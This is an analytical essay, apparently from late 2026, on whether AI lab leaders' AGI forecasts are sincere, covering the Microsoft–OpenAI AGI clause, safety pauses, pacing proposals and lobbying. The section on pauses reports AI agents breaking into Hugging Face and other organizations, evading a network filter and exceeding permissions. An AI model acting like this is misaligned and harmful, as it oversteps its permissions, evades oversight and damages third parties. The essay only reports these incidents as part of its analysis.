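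If funding drives the forecasts, each company's predicted date for AGI should move closer while it is raising money, then move back or become vague once it has the money. Companies raise money at different times, so their forecasts should change at different times, and an executive who doesn't need outside investors should hardly change his. If technical results drive the forecasts, the leaders of several labs should shorten theirs together soon after a striking result and lengthen them after a disappointment, whether or not their labs are raising money.

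The best test in the table is the winter of 2024–25. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model it had trained to reason through problems in steps. o3 answered difficult science questions better than people with doctorates in the subject. OpenAI said it also solved about a quarter of a set of very hard mathematical problems on which earlier models had made almost no progress. By the end of January Altman had gone from saying that progress was continuing to saying that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Amodei said he was more confident than he had ever been. Hassabis, who had said "as soon as 10 years" that autumn, now thought AGI was probably three to five years away. His forecast moved by more than the difference between those figures, because the first was the earliest date he would name and the second was the range he thought likely.

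Hassabis doesn't have to persuade outside investors, because Google pays for his lab. We would therefore expect his forecast to change that month if technical results drive forecasts, but not if funding alone does. But *Deep Hype* also mentions competition, and Hassabis competes with OpenAI for researchers and attention. A claim that covers funding, competition and the wish to lead is hard to test, because it fits almost anything a lab chief might say.

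Most of the labs' forecasts came close to a deal, but this is weak evidence for the funding theory, because a company that announces a large financing every four months is always within two months of one. Any forecast it made would look well timed. For example, Altman wrote his "few thousand days" forecast about a week before OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion round and less than two weeks after it released o1, its first reasoning model, and either event could have prompted him.

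Short timelines and fundraising can also share a cause. A good result makes researchers expect AGI sooner and makes investors more willing to invest. A lab chief who sincerely expects AGI soon will also want more computers soon, and has to raise money to get them. If 80% of strategic forecasts came close to a funding round, compared with 60% of sincere ones, finding a round near a forecast would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.33 in favour of strategy. That would raise the probability that the forecast was strategic from 50% to 57%.

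We would learn more about whether a lab chief believes his forecasts if he shortened his timeline during a funding round when the technology had not advanced, or if he lengthened it during a round. The table contains no clear example of either. It also contains no new date from the months after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, when a forecaster who follows results should have become more cautious.

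*Deep Hype* describes AGI as an "ever-receding" horizon, which would mean that leaders say "five years" every year. The record fairly clearly doesn't fit that description for Legg, Hassabis or Huang. Legg's date has stayed at 2028, which was seventeen years away when he wrote and is now two. Hassabis and Huang have both moved their dates closer. The description may still turn out to fit Amodei if he postpones his earliest date, which is almost here. So far, the forecasts in the table fit technical results better than they fit funding, but the table can't separate the effect of results from the effect of rivalry between the labs.

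### Huang from 2024 to 2026

At Stanford in March 2024, somebody asked Huang how long it would take to build computers that think like people. Nellis (2024), in *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years*, reports that Huang said it depended on the definition. If AGI meant passing human tests, he guessed that AI would do well on "every single one" within five years. He said AGI by other definitions might be much further away, because scientists still disagree about how the mind works and engineers need a defined goal. He had given a similar five-year estimate at a *New York Times* event the previous November.

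In March 2026 Huang seemed to go much further, when several outlets reported that he had declared AGI achieved. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, adds that Huang himself had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that the definition was Fridman's. Fridman described an AI that could "essentially do your job" by starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion, a definition he called "ridiculous" as he proposed it. He asked Huang whether such an AI was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away.

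"I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." When Fridman asked whether an AI could run such a company, Huang said it was possible and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last. He said an AI agent might make a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use before it went out of business. He then said that the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia was "zero percent".

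So Huang accepted only the part of Fridman's definition about a billion-dollar business. The definition started with an AI that could do Huang's job, and an AI that can't build Nvidia can't do that. In context, his headline remark is a much weaker claim, and he probably didn't mean that AI had matched skilled people at most cognitive work. Even the weaker claim was unproven by September, when the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that an AI-built billion-dollar business was still "a hypothetical".

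In a post on 6 September, Huang said that AGI had arrived but didn't define it. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". By Huang's own 2024 standard, the claim was doubtful. On one well-known test, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that OpenAI had designed to help it and 62.7% with the test organizers' standard software, and the organizers said they weren't claiming that it was AGI. But Huang's 2024 forecast runs until March 2029, and at this rate AI may well meet his standard before then.

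Huang has therefore used or accepted two meanings of AGI since 2024: passing every human test, and building a company worth a billion dollars, however briefly it lasts. Researchers have been proposing stricter definitions. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, mentions recent papers that find AGI has not been achieved and suggest new ways to measure it. Roytburg quotes a widely cited definition that requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult".

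This loose definition of AGI suits Nvidia. The company owned a $30 billion stake in OpenAI by September and hoped to sell it another 400,000 chips. Three months later, in written testimony about export controls, Huang didn't use the word AGI, as we would expect if he chose his words for each audience. But it is risky for a chip exporter to say publicly that AGI has arrived, since an official who took him literally would have a reason to stop the exports. The post makes more sense if Huang doesn't think AGI is especially dangerous or important.

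Other parts of the Fridman interview support that reading. Huang said that intelligence is a "functional thing" that is becoming a commodity, and that he doesn't romanticize it. He said he directs about sixty people who report to him, though all are better educated than he is and "superhuman" to him in their own fields. He also said that computer vision became superhuman around 2020, yet the number of radiologists grew because reading scans was only one of their tasks. Someone who thinks this way can consistently believe both that AGI is here and that life will go on much as before.

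Huang is less consistent about how ordinary the results will be. In the same conversation, he said it was reasonable to expect "the end of disease" and that people would probably understand the "biological machine" within five years. He also said he planned to send a humanoid robot into space and later transmit an AI version of himself to join it at the speed of light. Amodei promised medical advances on a similar scale in his 2024 essay. Although Huang calls AI controllable, he doesn't expect it to change the world as slowly as electricity did.

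### A contract that put a price on AGI

For almost seven years, OpenAI could have gained money and freedom by declaring that it had built AGI. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when a system met the definition of AGI in the company's charter, though no test can settle whether a system meets it.

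The terms changed several times:

| Agreement | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What OpenAI gained by reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition | OpenAI's board | Microsoft had no rights to the new technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | Not published | The same |
| October 2025 | A definition the companies didn't publish | OpenAI, then a panel of independent experts | Microsoft lost its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and access to OpenAI's research methods |
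| April 2026 | AGI no longer matters | Nobody | Nothing |

The $100 billion figure comes from documents that OpenAI gave its investors, which The Information, a technology news site, described in December 2024. It was the total profit that the earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Profit is a poor test of intelligence, because a popular chatbot with limited abilities might pass, while an AI that could do any scientist's job would fail if OpenAI gave it away. The figure does make sense as a business term, since it ensured that OpenAI couldn't cut off its investors before it could pay them.

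Under the 2025 terms, as Microsoft (2025) described them, the company kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if AGI arrived first. It kept access to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came sooner. But OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. The share was 20%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), so on revenue of $20 billion a year, verification would have saved OpenAI $4 billion a year.

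Each company described AGI in the way that suited its side of the contract. OpenAI benefited from a definition that was easy to meet. Altman said in January 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI, and around the same time that once somebody built it, "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way". By that description, OpenAI could claim AGI without showing that the world had changed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, set a stricter test, which was in his company's interest. He told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that it was nonsense for a company to announce its own AGI milestone, and that his benchmark was a world economy growing at 10% a year.

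The match doesn't prove that either man was insincere. Nadella had also played down AGI in 2023, and many economists with no stake in the contract would judge AI by growth too. Altman's words didn't fit the contract very closely, since he spoke of AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", which can't mean $100 billion of profit. OpenAI also never declared AGI when it stood to gain from doing so. But a false declaration would have started a legal fight with its largest backer, so the lack of one shows only that OpenAI didn't think it could win that fight.

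On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI removed the AGI clause. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In return Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, so OpenAI could sell through other cloud companies. A person familiar with Microsoft's thinking told The Irish Times that the company had traded exclusivity for certainty and no longer had to fear OpenAI "triggering the AGI clause". Microsoft evidently thought OpenAI might do so, though it may have feared an opportunistic claim to have reached AGI more than a real breakthrough.

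The exchange is also mild evidence about what OpenAI expected. The old terms continued the payments until the panel verified AGI, however long that took, while the new terms end them in 2030. OpenAI gained from the change if it thought verification would come after 2030 or never, but gave up three years of savings if it was confident of verification by the end of 2027. However, OpenAI had pressing reasons to settle, because its $50 billion arrangement with Amazon depended on selling through Amazon's cloud and Microsoft had reportedly considered suing over it. OpenAI may also have expected AGI soon but doubted that a panel would agree.

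Microsoft no longer has much reason to want a strict definition of AGI. The Decoder notes that Microsoft now profits from OpenAI mainly as a large shareholder, and a shareholder gains if investors think AGI is near.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke more freely after the clause was gone. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, he told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI, but left them to judge for themselves. TechSpot reports that he declared the start of an "AGI era". A year earlier, the same claim could have started a dispute worth billions of dollars. By September it could no longer affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft. That makes it somewhat better evidence of what Brockman thinks, although he was also launching a product. The company's own account didn't use the term.

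Brockman seems to have changed the definition, too. The Next Web says he used the charter's definition, "systems generally smarter than humans", but that wording comes from a later OpenAI post. The charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A model could be smarter than most people in conversation but still unable to do most of their jobs.

### Forecasts that have come due

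Few of these forecasts have reached their deadlines. By early December 2026 the results were as follows:

| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legg (2011): a "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt | End of 2019 | Late. Separate systems could do most of these things, but no well-known one did them all |
| Altman (January 2025): the first AI agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Partly right. Companies began to use agents, mainly for programming |
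| Amodei (March 2025): AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Missed. Anthropic reported a share above 90% for its own code in September 2026 |
| Amodei (October 2024): powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | None | Not yet, and the forecast allowed for a much later date |
| Anthropic (March 2025): powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | About March 2027 | Not yet |

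Anthropic's forecast to the White House matters most, because it was specific, was given to officials, and described what the company expected rather than what was possible. About four months remain before the forecast period ends. Parts of the forecast's description of powerful AI have come true or nearly so, since AI now writes most of Anthropic's code and agents can work for many hours on their own. But in its October 2026 prospectus Anthropic still described powerful AI as something to come, and on 30 November Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its successors without people. Powerful AI looks more likely to arrive late than on time, although on the present trend it may not be many years late.

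Legg's main forecast can't be scored yet. The year he considered most likely has passed without AGI, but on his curve even that year had only about an 8% chance. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. If AGI arrives by 2028, Legg may get credit for foresight, but his 50% forecast will score the same as if it hadn't.

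In every miss so far, the forecasters expected progress too soon, as Sutskever did in his 2017 emails. Until AGI arrives, a forecast of it can be shown to be too early but not too late, so these misses don't show that the labs are always too optimistic. The forecasts that have come due also had the shortest deadlines, so they were the most likely to be rash. Huang's estimate of five years for AI to pass human tests may turn out to have been too long.

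None of this shows whether the forecasters were sincere, and a correct forecast wouldn't either. If powerful AI appeared in February 2027, Anthropic's forecast would be correct even if its managers had picked the date to impress the White House.

How Anthropic handles a missed deadline would be better evidence. Leaders who believed the forecast should be able to explain what took longer than they expected and give a new date, while the easy course for leaders who only cared how it sounded would be to relax the definition until Claude met it. Anthropic's leaders hadn't relaxed the definition by October 2026. Amodei's 2024 essay described AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, and the prospectus describes AI that can exceed top experts in nearly all cognitive domains, which is at least as hard to reach.

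## Costs the companies have accepted, and what they lobby for

Anthropic gives up little by keeping a demanding definition of AGI, but a lab that halts a training run can lose sales and its lead over rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work in 2026, and the US government has also punished Anthropic for positions the company took.

### Pauses after security incidents

Four halts came within about two months:

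| Month | Company | What it stopped | How long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking skills, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests |
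| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it was confident of new safeguards | An agent in training had evaded a network filter |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India traces OpenAI's wider pause to the agent that evaded the filter, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

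People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI acknowledged a competitive cost from the September pause. It gave no figure. Axios put OpenAI's revenue at nearly $70 billion a year in late September. If the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, would have raised that by 5%, each month without it cost OpenAI roughly $300 million in revenue, plus revenue from any customers who left for Anthropic.

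But releasing the model might have cost more. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, and a senator had opened an investigation. A carmaker would also stop selling cars that kept crashing, whatever it believed about the future of cars. So the four pauses are good evidence that managers feared another incident, but they barely help us judge when those managers expect AGI.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

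On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents could do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That window runs from March to September 2027, so outsiders can check his estimate much sooner than most forecasts of AGI.

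Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable argument, but it also suits Anthropic, which was behind OpenAI in 2023. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that by September 2026 Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself.

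Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

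Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Outside evaluators take up staff time and might leak secrets, so this commitment put some burden on the company, though apparently less than Amodei's wording implied. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the labs have let evaluators in but haven't given them full employee-like access, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

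Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds that Hassabis supported the proposal, that Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. An executive who agrees that everyone should slow down gives up nothing until everyone does. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is better evidence that he meant it, because OpenAI could keep that promise even if no other company acted.

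Huang suspected "ulterior reasons" behind the labs' warnings, but his own rule for the industry was close to Amodei's. Hong quotes him as saying, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." They disagree about who decides when a lab is going too fast. Huang would leave that to the companies' engineers and existing law, while Amodei wants outsiders inside the labs and eventually a regulator.

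### Why a frightened lab might not stop alone

In February 2026, seven months before his essay, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). thezvi found the same attitude in the S-1. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would admit evaluators on its own, but that the rest of the slowdown had to include the whole industry.

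Critics can fairly say that the company dropped the promise just when it might have had to keep it. But this is more reason to doubt its willingness to make sacrifices for safety than to doubt that it believes its timelines. A lab that privately thought dangerous AI was decades away could have kept the promise without giving anything up, and still received credit for it.

The usual defence is that slowing down is a collective-action problem, in which each lab would be better off if all of them slowed but loses if it slows alone. An example with invented numbers shows when this defence works. Suppose two labs are racing, with a 20% chance that the race ends in catastrophe. If one lab stops alone, the chance falls to 18% and stopping costs that lab $400 billion. If both slow down, the chance falls to 10% and slowing costs each lab $50 billion.

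The lab should support a joint slowdown if it values avoiding the catastrophe at more than $500 billion, and should stop alone only if it values that at more than $20 trillion. A lab whose figure is between the two could sincerely ask for a law and still refuse to stop alone. But $20 trillion is less than the world economy produces in a year, so a lab that thinks the catastrophe is human extinction should value avoiding it at far more than that and, with these numbers, should stop. The defence works for such a lab only if stopping alone wouldn't reduce the danger at all, or would increase it by leaving the lead to someone more careless.

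In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic builds powerful AI carefully and its rivals copy its safety practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in that practice. He admits that Anthropic also speeds up the field by being ahead. He also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

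Amodei's critics could use his account of copying against him, though, because rivals that copy what Anthropic does might also copy a pause. Amodei could answer that a rival copies an evaluator programme to attract recruits, but would gain customers by ignoring a pause. Which of them is right depends on how other labs, the public and officials would react if a leading lab stopped and said why, and nobody knows because no leading lab has tried it.

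The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks each lab should stop whatever the others do, a position its advocates call SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, and thezvi and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have replied to him.

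OpenAI also uses the collective-action defence. Altman and Brockman wrote in their 30 November essay that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But OpenAI argued that a lab slowing down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI proposed common thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and promised to publish its own figures even though they are commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't verify those figures, because OpenAI calculates them on its private code. The essay didn't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

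A lab that saw no danger and only wanted to look responsible could make the same argument for waiting, so the argument is weak evidence that a lab is sincere. Refusing to stop unilaterally is also weak evidence of insincerity.

### What Anthropic did alone in November

Anthropic went slightly further on its own than its S-1 had suggested. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to the Associated Press, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would be extended if the safety work wasn't good enough by January. The delay is better evidence that Anthropic believes what it says than the earlier pauses, which came after Claude was found attacking a third party's servers.

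A six-week delay could cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion in revenue if the new model would raise sales by 20%. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Amodei also pointed out that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

Other effects reduce the cost of the delay. Anthropic could use the chips it had set aside for pretraining to serve customers in the meantime, and customers have been asking for more than it can supply. The company's shares also rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding about $190 billion to its market value. Amodei couldn't have counted on that, since the stock had fallen below its offering price of $83 the week before, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Other news may have contributed to the rise. But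 investors clearly didn't punish him for the delay, so it may turn out to cost Anthropic's owners little.

Anthropic also had ordinary reasons to do the work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. A business would guard such valuable property even if it never expected AGI. Besides dozens of employees it had moved earlier, Anthropic was moving more than 100 to safety projects. These 100 or more were about 2% of its roughly 5,300 staff, though they included some senior technical leaders. The company also had critics to answer, because METR had reported that month that Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold for AI-driven research.

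Amodei's second step was to have Anthropic wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude would lead to a loss of control, six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days. He compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

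Even 84 days is an overestimate because, as Häggström says, it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Anthropic can keep using its previous model in the meantime. If the new one would make research 10% faster, Anthropic would lose 1.4 days of progress in a 14-day wait and six to nine days in a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic could accept the shorter wait whether or not its leaders feared recursive self-improvement, so the wait is mainly useful as a trial of the rule they want for everyone.

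### What Anthropic's positions have cost it in Washington

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain as public relations. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let them use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". According to Nolan, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

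The defence contract at issue was worth up to $200 million, about 0.3% of what Anthropic now earns in a year. The larger danger is that companies with government business will avoid Claude. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts.

A company interested only in revenue would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic may have hoped to please its staff and civilian customers, or may not have expected such a harsh response, but it kept its position after the government acted. That is good evidence that its leaders care about limits on how people use AI, but not that they expect AGI soon. Someone could object to mass surveillance with today's models and still expect no better ones for thirty years.

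In June the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models. Boak (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* that the company responded by closing all public access to them. Anthropic was earning nearly $900 million a week that quarter, so if those models brought in a third of it, each week without them cost almost $300 million. The government imposed this cost, so it doesn't measure what Anthropic would give up voluntarily. But it shows that a lab's claims about its models' power can lose it money, which counts against the idea that alarming claims are simply good advertising.

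Asked about the controls, Huang said national security should come first but officials should be "very specific about the risk" before they restrict exports. He has long said the same about chips. Here he applied that principle to the models of a lab whose warnings he dislikes, although the lab is also an Nvidia customer and Nvidia has invested in it.

### Lobbying and public statements

Anthropic's requests to lawmakers mostly match what it says in public. In his November essay, Amodei backed three chip bills, which thezvi lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He also opposed a broad federal ban on state AI laws and said that complying with a new AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. For Anthropic, at least, that contradicts Huang's claim in September that the labs were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have".

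Anthropic's record is less consistent on the details. In 2024 it asked California's legislature to soften SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophes. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill. thezvi also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's later law, SB 53, and keeps a different one that it treats as the real one.

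Export controls on chips benefit Anthropic by weakening its Chinese rivals, but the company has also given up revenue from Chinese-owned customers. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which was a significant sum for Anthropic then. The decision fits the belief that powerful AI is near and that China mustn't have it, though it also pleased officials in Washington and kept Claude away from competitors who might copy it.

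OpenAI's lobbying has matched its public statements less closely. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) revealed that the company had privately argued in 2022 that the EU's AI Act shouldn't treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, saying that Congress should make such rules instead. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national regulation.

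A company can consistently want one federal licence and oppose fifty state laws. It could also ask for a federal law because it expects Congress not to pass one. Either way, OpenAI's lobbying is weak evidence of when it expects AGI, because a lab that expected AGI in 2028 and one that expected it in 2060 would both prefer rules that were easy to follow.

Nvidia's lobbying has matched both its public statements and its commercial interests. It fought the Biden administration's limits on sales to China, and in 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before Chinese ones. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill. When Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters, Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales". The Justice Department is now leading a criminal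 investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026).

Huang has been less consistent about rules for AI itself. In June he told the Associated Press that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards, but three months later he told CBS that existing law was enough. His view may have changed, or he may have meant that officials should apply the laws they already have. But during those three months, calls for a slowdown had grown much louder, and new rules had become a more immediate threat to Nvidia's customers.

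The companies' disclosures to Congress show how little they spent on federal lobbying until recently. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.76 million, Anthropic $720,000 and Nvidia $640,000. All three have spent more since, but political donations are now much larger:

- Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.
- Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, a political committee that began in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state AI laws. He and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump.
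- Nvidia contributed to Trump's new White House ballroom, as Huang confirmed in October 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren has criticized Huang for attending what she called a "$1 million-a-head dinner" at Trump's Florida club.

Even $25 million is a small sum for donors this rich, so the recipients are more informative than the amounts. Anthropic's money went to people who want the rules Amodei asks for. Some of Brockman's went to opponents of state regulation, although he wrote in November that labs should prove their safeguards before each increase in capability. He may want those standards to come from the industry or Congress, but so far he has spent more on resisting rules than on getting them passed. Nvidia's support for Trump makes sense for any company that needs his permission to export.

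### What a costly act by Nvidia would look like

Nvidia has recently chosen to give up sales only once, when it stopped shipping Hopper chips to China in November. It lost little, because other customers were waiting for chips. Huang was also out of office at the time, so the decision isn't evidence of what he believes.

Legal pressure could also have led Nvidia to stop the shipments, whatever it thought about AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors (Newsroom America), and congressional committees were looking into the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China (WFTV, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). When Trump welcomed Huang's return on 23 November, he told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of whether it had obeyed the export rules (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous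 vote*).

It is hard to find a policy that Nvidia has supported even though it would reduce the company's chip sales. But this doesn't suggest that Huang is insincere. Someone who thinks engineers can control his product doesn't have the reason to give up money that he would have if he thought it could kill everyone. We should therefore expect Huang to go on selling chips whether or not he believes what he says.

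Smaller commitments than a promise to pay for catastrophic damage would also test Huang's belief, and they would cost Nvidia little if AI is controllable. He says that product liability already deals with dangerous AI, so Nvidia could support extending it to companies that supply chips to a lab they know to be reckless. Nvidia could also write into its contracts that it will stop supplying a lab that fails an independent safety test. Huang told Ezra Klein that labs that can't control their products should shut down, and such a clause would commit Nvidia to giving up its sales to any customer that turned out to be such a lab.

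## Forecasters with less at stake, and interested forecasts in other industries

Nvidia and the labs might make the same forecasts if they had nothing to sell, so it is useful to compare their forecasts with those of people who sell neither chips nor models. If these people expect AGI at about the same time as a company does, the company's financial interest needn't explain much of its forecast. Financial interest could explain why a company expects AGI decades sooner than they do, but so could a different definition of AGI or the kind of person who goes to work at a lab.

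### When other people expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff, which had 339 members when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, it asked both groups how likely most of the panel was to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they expected this to happen if it did.

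The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly. It has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, assuming it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the probability is about 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% in about 2057.

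AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 of them and asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation, and they gave 2116. Machines that met the first definition could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference must come from the wording. Sarma and colleagues add that even with one definition, asking the question differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. In early 2026 they still treated the 2023 survey as the newest large one, although AI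 Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register a forecast. To count as its "first general AI system", an AI must pass a long conversational test, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on exam questions and programming problems. In July 2026, the central date among about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, points out that the model car requirement could delay the date because robotics lags, but also that a system might pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs. It also suggests that Metaculus may attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

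The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI outperforms the best programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. Extrapolating from that pace alone, superintelligence would come between spring 2028 and early 2029, though the group's own forecasts combine several methods.

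| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What counts | Central date or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel laureates in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, adjusted for pace | Mid-2026 | Superintelligence | 2028 to early 2029 |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | Human-level AI | 2028 to 2030 |
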